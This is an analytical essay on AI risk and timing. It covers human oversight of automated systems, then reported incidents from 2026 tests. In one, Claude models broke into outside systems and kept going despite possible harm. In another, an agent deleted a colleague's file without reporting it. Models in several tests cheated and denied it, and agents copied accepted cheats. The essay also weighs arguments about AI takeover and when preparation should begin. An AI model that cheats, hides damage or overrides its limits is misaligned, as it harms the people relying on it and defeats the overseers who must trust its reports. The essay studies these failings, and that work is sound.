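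Monitoring is also hard, because even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to keep their attention, but people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the plant has a computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than a person, yet a person has to check those decisions, which she called "an impossible task".

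Bainbridge's remedies included regular periods of manual control, simulator practice, and computers that make decisions slowly enough for people to follow, even if this reduces efficiency. Simulators can teach general strategies, but they cannot prepare people for a specific fault that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge thought that a process that can fail within seconds needed a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

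People who supervise AI agents seem to have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed a coding agent's commands and caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones. The testers might have taken more care on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative to human review. But even if the true figure were three times as high, reviewers would miss most of the dangerous commands.

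The evidence that people lose skills is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that tested this directly. Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. Working without the AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over those months might explain the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used such a system, and found no loss of skill. Neither study fully tests Bainbridge's claim, because the doctors were still doing the examinations themselves, whereas the operators she described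 had stopped running the plant.

### What AI agents did in tests in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious incident, a model published malicious software that outside systems installed.

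Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and regarded them as closer to operational failures. The models' written reasoning often described the outside world as a simulation, and the company took this at face value. It later reran parts of the most serious incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing and that their behaviour was reckless, meaning they pursued the task even when doing so could cause harm. It found no attempt to hide anything, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

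The limits of Anthropic's tests and investigation are at least as relevant to the control premise. Its tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and its investigators found no single root cause in the training. One kind of monitor would have missed the worst incident, though others would have caught it. In a simulated re-enactment, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for two newer models. That is a big improvement, but Anthropic is unsure how well behaviour in a simulation predicts behaviour outside one. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

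The security company Gray Swan tests for a milder failing called reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without properly doing the work. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent told to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

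A range that wide suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating, and it shows that some still have far to go. Even at 0.8%, an agent that attempted a thousand such tasks would cheat about eight times, although the scenarios probably offer more temptation than everyday work does. Other testers have also found cheating across developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models a set of cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

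### Are these ordinary bugs?

Many computer scientists see nothing new in such failures. In UW News' *Q&A* (2026), the security researcher Franziska Roesner said she was somewhat alarmed by the summer's break-ins because companies were running complex connected systems with little standard safeguarding or auditing. She thought the results would not surprise security experts and had been sensationalised as AI risk. Her colleague Noah A. Smith stressed that the behaviour depended heavily on the models' tools and access. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect ordinary methods of control to help a great deal.

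Several facts support this view. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. The newer models did better in the re-enactment, and the best rates in Gray Swan's test are low.

An engineer can usually fix an ordinary software bug by finding the code that caused it and changing it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI models as "grown, not crafted", because developers adjust billions of numbers through training and can't tell from those numbers how the model will behave. Engineers can still restrict what a system they don't understand has access to, but agents are useful largely because people let them use email, run code and spend money.

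Some ordinary remedies, such as having a reviewer reject work that cheats, may also work less well than expected. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before they had seen any teammate's work. Among those that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. Cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. The experiments were designed to study cheating, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere. They suggest that catching a cheat is not enough if other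 agents can still see it.

Roesner's view is compatible with the modest conclusion. Even if the missing safeguards are ordinary, somebody still has to install them, check that they work and keep them in place when they slow the business down. She mainly disagrees with people who treat the break-ins as early signs of a machine takeover.

### From failures to catastrophe

Most known failures have done little damage. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports from users of AI agents. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of the incidents negligible and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about failures than successes, so the collection can't show how often agents fail. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's more selective catalogue, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against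 their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and showed some element of deception.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the inference in its title, which people often draw from such results. The inference is reasonable as a warning, but deleting a colleague's file is far less serious than ending civilisation. Neth partly connects the two by pointing out that some actions are irreversible, so a machine that almost always defers to people could still do enormous harm the one time it doesn't. This makes catastrophe possible if machines have enough power to cause it, but it doesn't establish that they will have that power or use it that way.

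Kraus argues that Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open, one of which is how hard it is to align a superintelligence, or give it goals compatible with human interests. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, where engineers may get no chance to correct an error. They also compare training to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream. Kraus replies that no engineer supervised evolution or paused it to run tests and make changes. AI systems might also help with alignment research, but Yudkowsky and Soares answer that any system able to solve the problem would itself be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system that is clever enough to help but wouldn't kill anyone.

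It is also unclear whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. They point out that a superintelligence could think much faster than people, copy itself within minutes and invent weapons that nobody had anticipated. But intelligence isn't the same as power, and Kraus notes that better security at AI companies and biological laboratories would make a takeover harder, that cheap AI models could monitor the dangerous ones, and that billions of other capable agents might oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to side with each other instead, since nobody would know how to align them either. Whether a takeover would succeed therefore depends partly on how hard alignment is.

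The last concerns what happens before anyone builds superhuman AI. In the book's fictional takeover, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful rules for AI. Kraus called these assumptions unrealistic, and events have partly supported that criticism. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude. By the time the two produced it, AI companies were testing their models and publishing some of the worst results, although Anthropic's tests had still missed the problem behind its incidents.

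Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that methods that work on an AI too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first one strong enough to do so. Kraus accepts that this could happen but sees no reason to expect such an abrupt change. If abilities increase gradually, developers can learn from each generation of systems and apply the lessons to the next.

Kraus seems right that none of these questions has a settled answer. That is a good reason to reject Yudkowsky's remark to a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI, but a much weaker objection to the stakes premise, which requires only that catastrophe be a serious possibility. Kraus himself adds that uncertainty "cuts both ways" and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

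### Which steps use a forecast

The modest conclusion does not depend on a forecast, because agents already take shortcuts that their users would forbid, and reviewers already miss dangerous commands. The results about off switches are mathematical, so they apply to any agent that meets the assumptions, whenever it is built.

The strong conclusion assumes that some systems will become capable enough to defeat the people and machines trying to stop them, and that the methods that control weaker systems will fail on these stronger ones. Evidence could count against both assumptions. If misbehaviour kept falling as models became more capable, for example, and the improvement held up outside tests, there would be less reason to expect control to fail. But neither assumption includes a date, and Yudkowsky and Soares spend little time on when superintelligence might arrive. Their argument would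 apply equally if it arrived in 2090 instead of 2030, though people would have had another sixty years to work on the problem.

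## Does acting now require that advanced AI is near?

Even if advanced AI were sixty years away, whether to wait would depend on how long it takes to prepare. Stuart Russell said in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the case for AI safety "isn't about imminence", and compared advanced AI to a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2067. He had made the same comparison in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, with the collision in 2069. He said then that people wouldn't wait until 2068 to start work. They would begin a worldwide emergency project at once, because nobody could say in advance how much time it needed.

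In his book *Human Compatible*, also from 2019, Russell wrote that he personally expected superintelligence in about eighty years. He was fairly confident that there was some time to prepare, because several major breakthroughs were still missing. But he wanted researchers to start early on a major change. He asked them to stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective, the standard approach in AI and several related fields, and to build machines that infer what people want from their behavior. The economist Robin Hanson quotes Russell's remarks in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, and suggests that eighty years seemed short to Russell because this task was so large.

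David Krueger, an AI researcher interviewed for the same article as Russell, favors starting early because he expects international coordination on AI to take decades. Preparation could therefore be urgent even if dangerous AI is decades away. If several kinds of preparation are necessary, work has to start early enough for the slowest to finish in time. Engineers might learn to oversee advanced AI in five years, but their method would be of limited use if governments needed another thirty to agree that every developer must use it.

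### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known argument for waiting comes from Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that in hundreds of years people might have colonised Mars and be dying of pollution there, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference the next year, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

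Ng claimed both that the danger was very distant and that nobody could yet do useful work on it. To support the first claim, he noted that translation programs had read far more text than any person could in a lifetime, yet still translated worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

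In February 2026 he gave a shorter forecast, putting AGI decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. He defined AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, such as learning to drive. His 2015 guess of hundreds or perhaps thousands of years was about evil machines, so the two forecasts concern different things. Still, a wait of decades gives much less support to the comparison with Mars, and if Krueger is right about coordination, decades would leave no time to spare.

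Russell objected that the comparison works only because it seems so unlikely that anyone would try to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already putting enormous resources into more capable AI. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. This is a good answer to the suggestion that advanced AI is an idle fantasy, but it doesn't answer Ng's second claim, because people might be heading for Mars and still have no idea, this early, how to prevent overcrowding there. That claim has weakened because researchers now have agents to study, and those agents sometimes cheat and break into other people's computers.

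### Where the asteroid comparison fails

Nobody has information about AI comparable to what astronomers can learn about an asteroid. Once astronomers have measured an asteroid's orbit well enough, they can say when and where it will hit. They can also estimate its size, so engineers know roughly what they have to push and how hard.

Hanson made this objection in his review. He thought Russell's warning was less like a warning of an asteroid due in 2069 than like being told that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with us at an unknown time, and that we will know far more about it a decade beforehand. He also compared it to a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500, which people could have fully believed and still had no useful way to act on. Hanson wrote that in such cases it is usually best to collect general resources and wait until one knows more. He pointed out that engineers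 have almost always waited until they had a fairly concrete idea of a system's design before working out how to prevent particular failures.

The rules that asteroid specialists use support Russell's argument better than his imaginary asteroid does. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) is an international body that plans missions against asteroids. Its *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) recommends that mission planning begin when an object more than 50 metres across has a greater than 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. Preparations on the ground should begin when an object more than 20 metres across has a greater than 10% chance of hitting within 20 years. So the specialists don't require a collision to be certain or near before they act. They also match the effort to the odds. In *Planetary Defense Conference Exercise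 2017*, a rehearsal for such an emergency, one working group recommended making plans and as many observations as possible at the 1% level, but advised against building or launching anything.

AI differs most from asteroids in that no such observations can reduce our uncertainty about it to the same degree. Big Think describes how a search programme called Spaceguard tracked 93% of asteroids larger than a kilometre and more than 98% of those at least ten kilometres across, which are big enough to threaten extinction. The estimated risk of being hit by one of these larger asteroids was about one in two hundred million per year before the search, and is now below one in fifteen billion. The search cost a few hundred million dollars. An astronomer who gives a 1% chance of impact has calculated it from an orbit, whereas a person who gives a 1% chance of transformative AI within some period is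 making a judgement.

The asteroid rules also offer some evidence on Krueger's figure of decades. The group began work on its thresholds in April 2015 and gave itself two years to agree on a few numbers for a danger that no country wants to bring about. An agreement on AI would require countries to give up something they are competing for, so it could easily take much longer, though this comparison is hardly enough to establish how long.

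Russell has another comparison that fits AI better, because it gives a range of arrival times instead of a date. In the story, which TIME retells from his book, an alien civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. The comparison is still imperfect because the aliens have said they will come, while the arrival of advanced AI is not guaranteed.

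### An arrival that people can foresee but not date

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people can know a technology is coming without knowing when. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrote a letter in 1939 to warn the United States about nuclear weapons. Even Szilard, who had been the first to predict nuclear chain reactions, couldn't have said that a bomb would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it easy to predict that dangerous AI will arrive but hard to predict when, and they don't claim to be able to predict the date.

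Much of their evidence consists of forecasts that were too slow. In 2021, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. The forecast moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. In 1903, about two months before the Wright brothers flew, the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years.

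These examples all involve people who expected too little. Turing's forecast for 2000 and Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine were too early, as were many others. The record suggests that forecasters are unreliable about dates, which is the point Yudkowsky and Soares need here, but it gives no reason to think that the next advance will come sooner than expected.

Hanson's comparison with 1500 leaves out cases like Szilard's letter. By 1939 physicists knew which reaction a bomb would use, so they could start work without knowing how long it would take. AI in 2026 seems closer to 1939 than to 1500 in this respect. Some of the concrete systems Hanson wanted to wait for now exist, although the ones that eventually prove dangerous may work quite differently.

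People who don't know when advanced AI will arrive can still assign probabilities to different dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people should spread their probabilities widely instead of choosing between short and long timelines. He forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038. He gives an 80% chance that it is between 3 and 100 years away, and about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years.

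Ord has two reasons for such a wide range. The first is that well-informed people disagree, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong. The second is that many of those people are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and he left a 10% chance that it was more than 25 years away.

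Humility is a better reason for Ord to use a wide distribution than for him to centre it where he does. Someone could be just as uncertain but spread their probabilities from 2060 to 2400. Ord could reply that this person is also dismissing the many informed people who expect AI earlier, and that seems right. But the median of 2038 is still one philosopher's judgement, and the arithmetic that follows is only as reliable as that judgement.

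### What a delay costs

Suppose preparation takes *L* years and begins after a delay of *d* years. It is late if AI arrives before year *L* + *d*. If AI arrives before year *L*, the work would have been late even without the delay, so the delay makes a difference only when AI arrives between year *L* and year *L* + *d*. Writing *F*(*t*) for the probability that AI arrives within *t* years, the cost of the delay is

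*F*(*L* + *d*) − *F*(*L*)

Take five years of work and count from March 2026, when Ord published his figures. He gives AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so work begun at once is in time with a probability of 80%. If people begin seven years later they finish in year twelve, which is 2038, his median. The probability of being in time is then 50%, and the delay has cost 30 percentage points. The same delay has very different costs for people with other beliefs:

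| Belief about when AI arrives | In time if work begins now | In time if work begins in seven years | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's distribution | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Certainly in 40 years | 100% | 100% | nothing |
| 1% chance this century | at least 99% | at least 99% | at most 1 point |
| Certainly in 3 years | 0% | 0% | nothing |

In the last row, AI is certain to arrive in three years, so nobody would have any reason to begin a project that takes five, and they would have to find something quicker to do. The case for starting a particular piece of work now therefore does not require a near date, and a near date can weaken it.

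The second row changes if the preparation takes longer. Suppose it takes 35 years, which is roughly what Krueger has in mind for coordination, and AI will certainly arrive in 40. Work begun now would finish five years early, but the seven-year delay that made no difference before would now make it finish two years too late.

So the argument for starting now requires a real chance that AI will arrive within the planning horizon, the period in which a delay could make the work late. It doesn't require that AI be near. How big the chance must be depends on the stakes and the cost of the work. Asteroid specialists think a 1% chance is enough to begin planning, and cutting the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point might be worth a few researchers' salaries, although arguments that rest on very small probabilities have their own problems. Suppose someone gives AI a 2% chance of arriving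 within five years and a 10% chance within twelve. If waiting meant the work would be finished in twelve years instead of five, it would raise the chance of being late by 8 percentage points. That person would have a reason to start now despite being much more sceptical than Ord.

People made similar arguments before ChatGPT. Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls in *‘Long’ timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* that "short timelines" used to mean a real chance of very advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. People who held this view said preparation should begin because it could take years or decades. Their opponents replied that there was no sign of such AI in the next 30 years or so, and that the effort would be wasted. Toner thinks this was a perfectly sensible disagreement. This history supports Russell, because the advocates of preparation were not relying on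 AI arriving within a few years. It also shows that the case always depended partly on forecasts, since both sides thought that whether to start preparing depended on what might happen over the next few decades.

The example oversimplifies by treating work as worthless if it is a day late, though half-finished preparation may be better than none. It also treats AI as arriving on a particular day, whereas Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers climbing towards it can't say at which step they entered the mist, but it still makes sense for them to rope themselves together beforehand.

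### Can people hurry the preparation?

Hanson's best argument for waiting is that *L* isn't fixed. He debated this with Wei Dai in 2019, in the comments on Dai's post *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. Hanson argued that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, and much less on how many years they take. Money saved now grows, and people will know more later about what to spend it on, so a big push near the end could achieve more than a long effort that starts today. He still thought a few people should follow the problem and tell everybody else if it seemed to be approaching.

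Others in the discussion doubted that money could replace time. One cited the invention of general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that even fifty Einsteins would not have finished fifty times as fast. Another guessed that a software project's output is proportional to the time spent multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers, so going from 10 programmers to 100 only halves the time. But the same person added that if the solution needs a single breakthrough that a small team could make, the chance of success should grow in proportion to the number of teams. Nobody knows which kind of problem AI oversight is, and it may well be both.

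Even if Hanson is right about resources, waiting carries a risk that money can't remove. Suppose the safety work would take five years if it started now, but only one year if it started seven years from now. Waiting would mean finishing in year eight instead of year five, which would be too late if AI arrived between those years.

His position therefore depends on a clear sign of danger coming at least *L* years before the danger does, which would make waiting safe. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), Hanson describes a future in which many competing companies sell AI of similar ability, progress is gradual, and people deal with most problems as they appear. If a taxi firm's scheduling system stopped sending cars to passengers, for example, the firm would soon notice and replace it. Five years earlier, on the same blog, he had argued that early work mainly makes sense if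 one AI system could become more powerful than the rest of the world put together within hours or months, which he thought unlikely.

Ord disagrees about the warning. He thinks uncertainty about timing will probably last until the events happen, when only the bluntest responses will be left. He compares a minister who picks the most convenient timeline to the mayor of a town beside a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can find experts who think it credible that the volcano won't erupt, but that doesn't justify assuming it won't.

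If Hanson is right and the warning comes ten years ahead, there will be time for work that takes five years but not for work that takes thirty. Dai thought that the safest ways of aligning AI required answers to hard philosophical problems, which might take a century to find, so he considered the work urgent even if AGI was more than a hundred years away. Hanson doubted that the philosophy would be much use and expected the valuable work to come once people could see what the systems looked like. Much of their disagreement was about what kind of preparation would help, and a better forecast of AGI would not have settled it.

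### Early work is harder to aim

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord presented the case for waiting more sympathetically than most people who want to start now do. He called the main problem with early work nearsightedness, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may discover that a different kind mattered, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

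Nearsightedness can outweigh the advantage of starting early. In the example above, work begun now has an 80% chance of being in time, compared with 50% for work begun in seven years. If the early work were only a tenth as useful, its expected value would be 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, compared with 0.5 for the later work, so waiting would be about six times better. The two options are equally good when early work is 62.5% as useful as later work. Ord's figure of a tenth was for a danger he then expected in 25 to 35 years, so nearsightedness should be less of a problem on his current timeline.

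Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Ord's examples include training, building up a field, and finding out whether people are heading in the wrong direction. An hour spent persuading others to join could produce a hundred hours of work later, and those people can work on whatever proves most important. He therefore recommended spending the following decade mainly on such work and doing more of the direct research on particular dangers in the decades after it. That first decade ended in 2024, so direct research now fits even the timetable of someone worried about nearsightedness. Ord has since written about how these considerations should affect long projects today, such as books and doctorates.

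He also considered what he called serial depth, the possibility that some research has to be done in sequence, just as builders can't start the second storey of a skyscraper until they have finished the first. He was least sure of this consideration, because the business examples he knew suggested that an early start was worth a couple of years at most. This is some evidence against very long lead times, though designing a product may be a poor guide to founding a science or negotiating a treaty.

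In a note added later, Ord credits his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt with another reason for early research. If the number of people working on AI safety grows every year, then the sooner advanced AI arrives, the less safety work will have been done and the more difference each additional researcher would make. Direct research now is therefore a hedge against AI coming sooner than expected. The argument holds even if an early arrival is unlikely, as long as it isn't too unlikely to matter.

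### Discounting later harm

Economists usually give a future harm less weight than the same harm today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, they divide a harm *t* years away by 1.03 raised to the power *t*. A harm 12 years away counts for about 70% of its full size, one 40 years away for 31%, and one 100 years away for about 5%.

Discounting makes little difference to the example based on Ord's distribution, because the delay matters only if AI arrives between years 5 and 12. At 3% a year, the loss of 30 points shrinks to between 21 and 26. Discounting makes a big difference to Dai's argument, which would otherwise support urgency even if the danger were a century away. Discounting therefore makes the case for acting now depend partly on when AI arrives, which Russell wanted to avoid.

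Discounting the future also reduces the stakes. If every future year would be worth as much as this one without discounting, then at a discount rate of 3% a year, all the years after the next hundred are together worth less than two years today. Anyone who fears extinction mainly because future generations would never live would lose most of that reason for concern, though the deaths of people alive at the time would still count.

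Whether to discount in this way depends on the reason for doing so. One reason is that money can earn a return. Ord noted in 2014 that a few percent a year would let savers buy twice as much work after two or three decades. But this is a reason to delay only if money can buy the necessary work later, and Dai argued that AI safety was short of talented people rather than funds, and would probably remain so. Research time left unused now doesn't grow into more research time later, as savings can. The other reason is caring less about harm because it comes later. That is a moral view about future people, and how defensible it is doesn't depend on when AI arrives.

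## Which plans change if advanced AI comes later?

People who agree that work on AI safety should begin now may still need to do different work, depending on when they expect advanced AI. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research by the end of next year has no time to train students, while someone who expects this in 2045 has plenty. But a detailed emergency plan for today's models may be useless by 2045.

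Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a January research note that the organisation itself calls rough, compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development:

- End of 2027: one of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first, and AI then improves very quickly, mostly through better software. The world looks much as it does now, with no binding international agreements on such AI.
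- End of 2035: an American company probably still leads, but China might. Today's leaders may have fallen behind, perhaps after a brief AI winter, and governments have had years to get used to AI.
- End of 2045: China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. AI probably improves more slowly once it has automated research, so people may have time to put human-level AI to work on safety.

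Some plans suit only an early date or only a late one. Forethought thinks that investing in today's leading AI companies makes most sense if advanced AI arrives in 2027, because a later date leaves time for their value to crash or for rivals to overtake them. Other plans take longer to produce results, such as outreach to high-school students, building up AI safety research in China, and supporting candidates for state office, who may eventually reach more powerful positions. Some work is useful whenever advanced AI arrives. For example, research aimed at an early date also trains people who can work on other problems if AI comes late.

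### Where effort counts for most

Forethought defines leverage as the impact a strategy would have if a given scenario came true. People choosing a strategy also have to consider how likely the scenario is. If one project would do two units of good in the 2027 scenario and another would do one unit in the 2035 scenario, the second is the better choice for anyone who thinks the 2035 scenario is more than twice as likely as the 2027 one.

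The note divides impact into two parts:

takeover impact = reduction in the chance of an AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover

Preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup would be an example of trajectory impact because it would improve a future in which AI had not taken over.

Forethought finds that work to prevent AI takeover has the most leverage if AI arrives in 2 to 10 years. Researchers who can start immediately probably achieve most at the short end of that range, where the risk is higher and fewer people are working on it. Forethought suggests that funders instead concentrate on scenarios near 2035. New researchers need training and new organisations take time to grow, so donors would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before 2028. The effective altruism community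 has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by between two and six. Donors might also be able to pay for human-level AI systems to do research by then, if people could control them. But governments and other donors would probably be spending more, which would leave fewer neglected opportunities.

Work on improving the future after advanced AI arrives has the most leverage if AI is more than ten years away, mainly because people are then more likely to avoid a takeover. But Forethought acknowledges a serious counterargument, that today's models learn from human writing and may be easier to align than whatever replaces them. The AI safety community also has close ties to the leading AI companies, and would probably lose influence if a government or a Chinese company overtook them.

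### What the percentages rest on

Forethought estimates that a future without a takeover is worth 30 to 50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and 55 to 90% more than in the 2045 one. Work aimed at 2027 would therefore have to reduce takeover risk by 30 to 50% more than work aimed at 2035 to do as much good.

Mia and Will, who wrote the note, each calculated these figures by multiplying four probabilities. Every probability assumes that AI has not taken over and that the steps above it in the table have gone well. Mia's figure comes first in each cell.

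| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They avoid mistakes in moral reflection and in bargaining with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
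| Value of the future, as stated in the note | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, so the top of the second range should apparently be about 75% instead of 90%. The assumptions matter more. The calculation counts only the chance of a nearly ideal future, so a merely decent one adds nothing. It also depends heavily on a judgement about China. Both authors think China is more likely to gain a decisive advantage if AI comes later, and they put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if it does. If Mia had treated a Chinese advantage as no riskier than an American one, her 2045 figure in the first row would rise from 75% to about 94%, the highest of the three dates.

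The largest differences between dates are in the third and fourth rows, where the evidence is weakest. Mia calls her numbers there "illegible guesses", and Will feels particularly unsure about the fourth row. When they started, they expected later dates to look better, and they say they could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario first if they had made the estimates on another day. They think their most important point is that people should weigh how good the future would be as well as how much risk they can remove. That seems right, but the percentages are too unreliable to guide anyone's career. The difference between money and researchers is better supported, because it depends mostly on how long hiring and training take.

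### Projects that pay off slowly

In his Forethought essay on broad timelines, Toby Ord lists work that takes years to produce results, including founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, writing a book, taking a doctorate, doing foundational research, changing careers, rising through a government department, and training students in AI safety and governance. Most of this work would do less good over three years than quicker work, but some of it grows enormously over longer periods. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ord didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they first met ten years ago, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners.

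Ord used to think there was no time to write another book. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, including the time to write and publish it. On his forecast, there is an 80% chance that advanced AI arrives later than that, so the book has 80% of the value it would have if it were certain to be in time. Writing it is still the best choice if that full value is at least 1.25 times the value of the best quick alternative. A project that takes twelve years keeps half its value, so its full value has to be at least twice that of the quick alternative.

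Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. His examples show how much a slow project can achieve, but they are all successes, and a fair estimate would have to include the movements that failed.

If advanced AI comes later, these projects will also have to succeed in a different world. Ord suggests that by 2035 a burst bubble may have removed today's leading companies, China may be ahead in chips, and high unemployment may have given the public strong feelings about AI. He therefore recommends plans that depend less on who is in charge now. He thinks the world as a whole does too little to prepare for early AI, and that people who already work on AI safety may do too little to take advantage of a late arrival.

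People can also plan badly by treating a forecast as a deadline. *Enough about AI timelines*, an April 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people who abandoned projects that might have peaked in 2029 and spent months looking for faster but worse ones. They had forgotten that a project can do good before it peaks, and that AI has a 50% chance of arriving after the median forecast date.

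### Do timelines matter to strategy at all?

Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, doubted that better forecasts would change much. In *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (2022), he argued that timeline research had already produced its most useful result, that AGI this century was a serious possibility. He said people needed to improve risk assessment, get developers to coordinate, start on regulation and do basic safety research whatever the date. He accepted that AGI in one year would call for different actions than AGI in a hundred, but thought most choices would stay the same within a more reasonable range.

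He and his colleagues had correctly predicted, with high confidence, that AI would get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022, but the forecast had not helped them prepare very much. They still had to examine each system when it appeared and bring in people who had ignored the earlier predictions.

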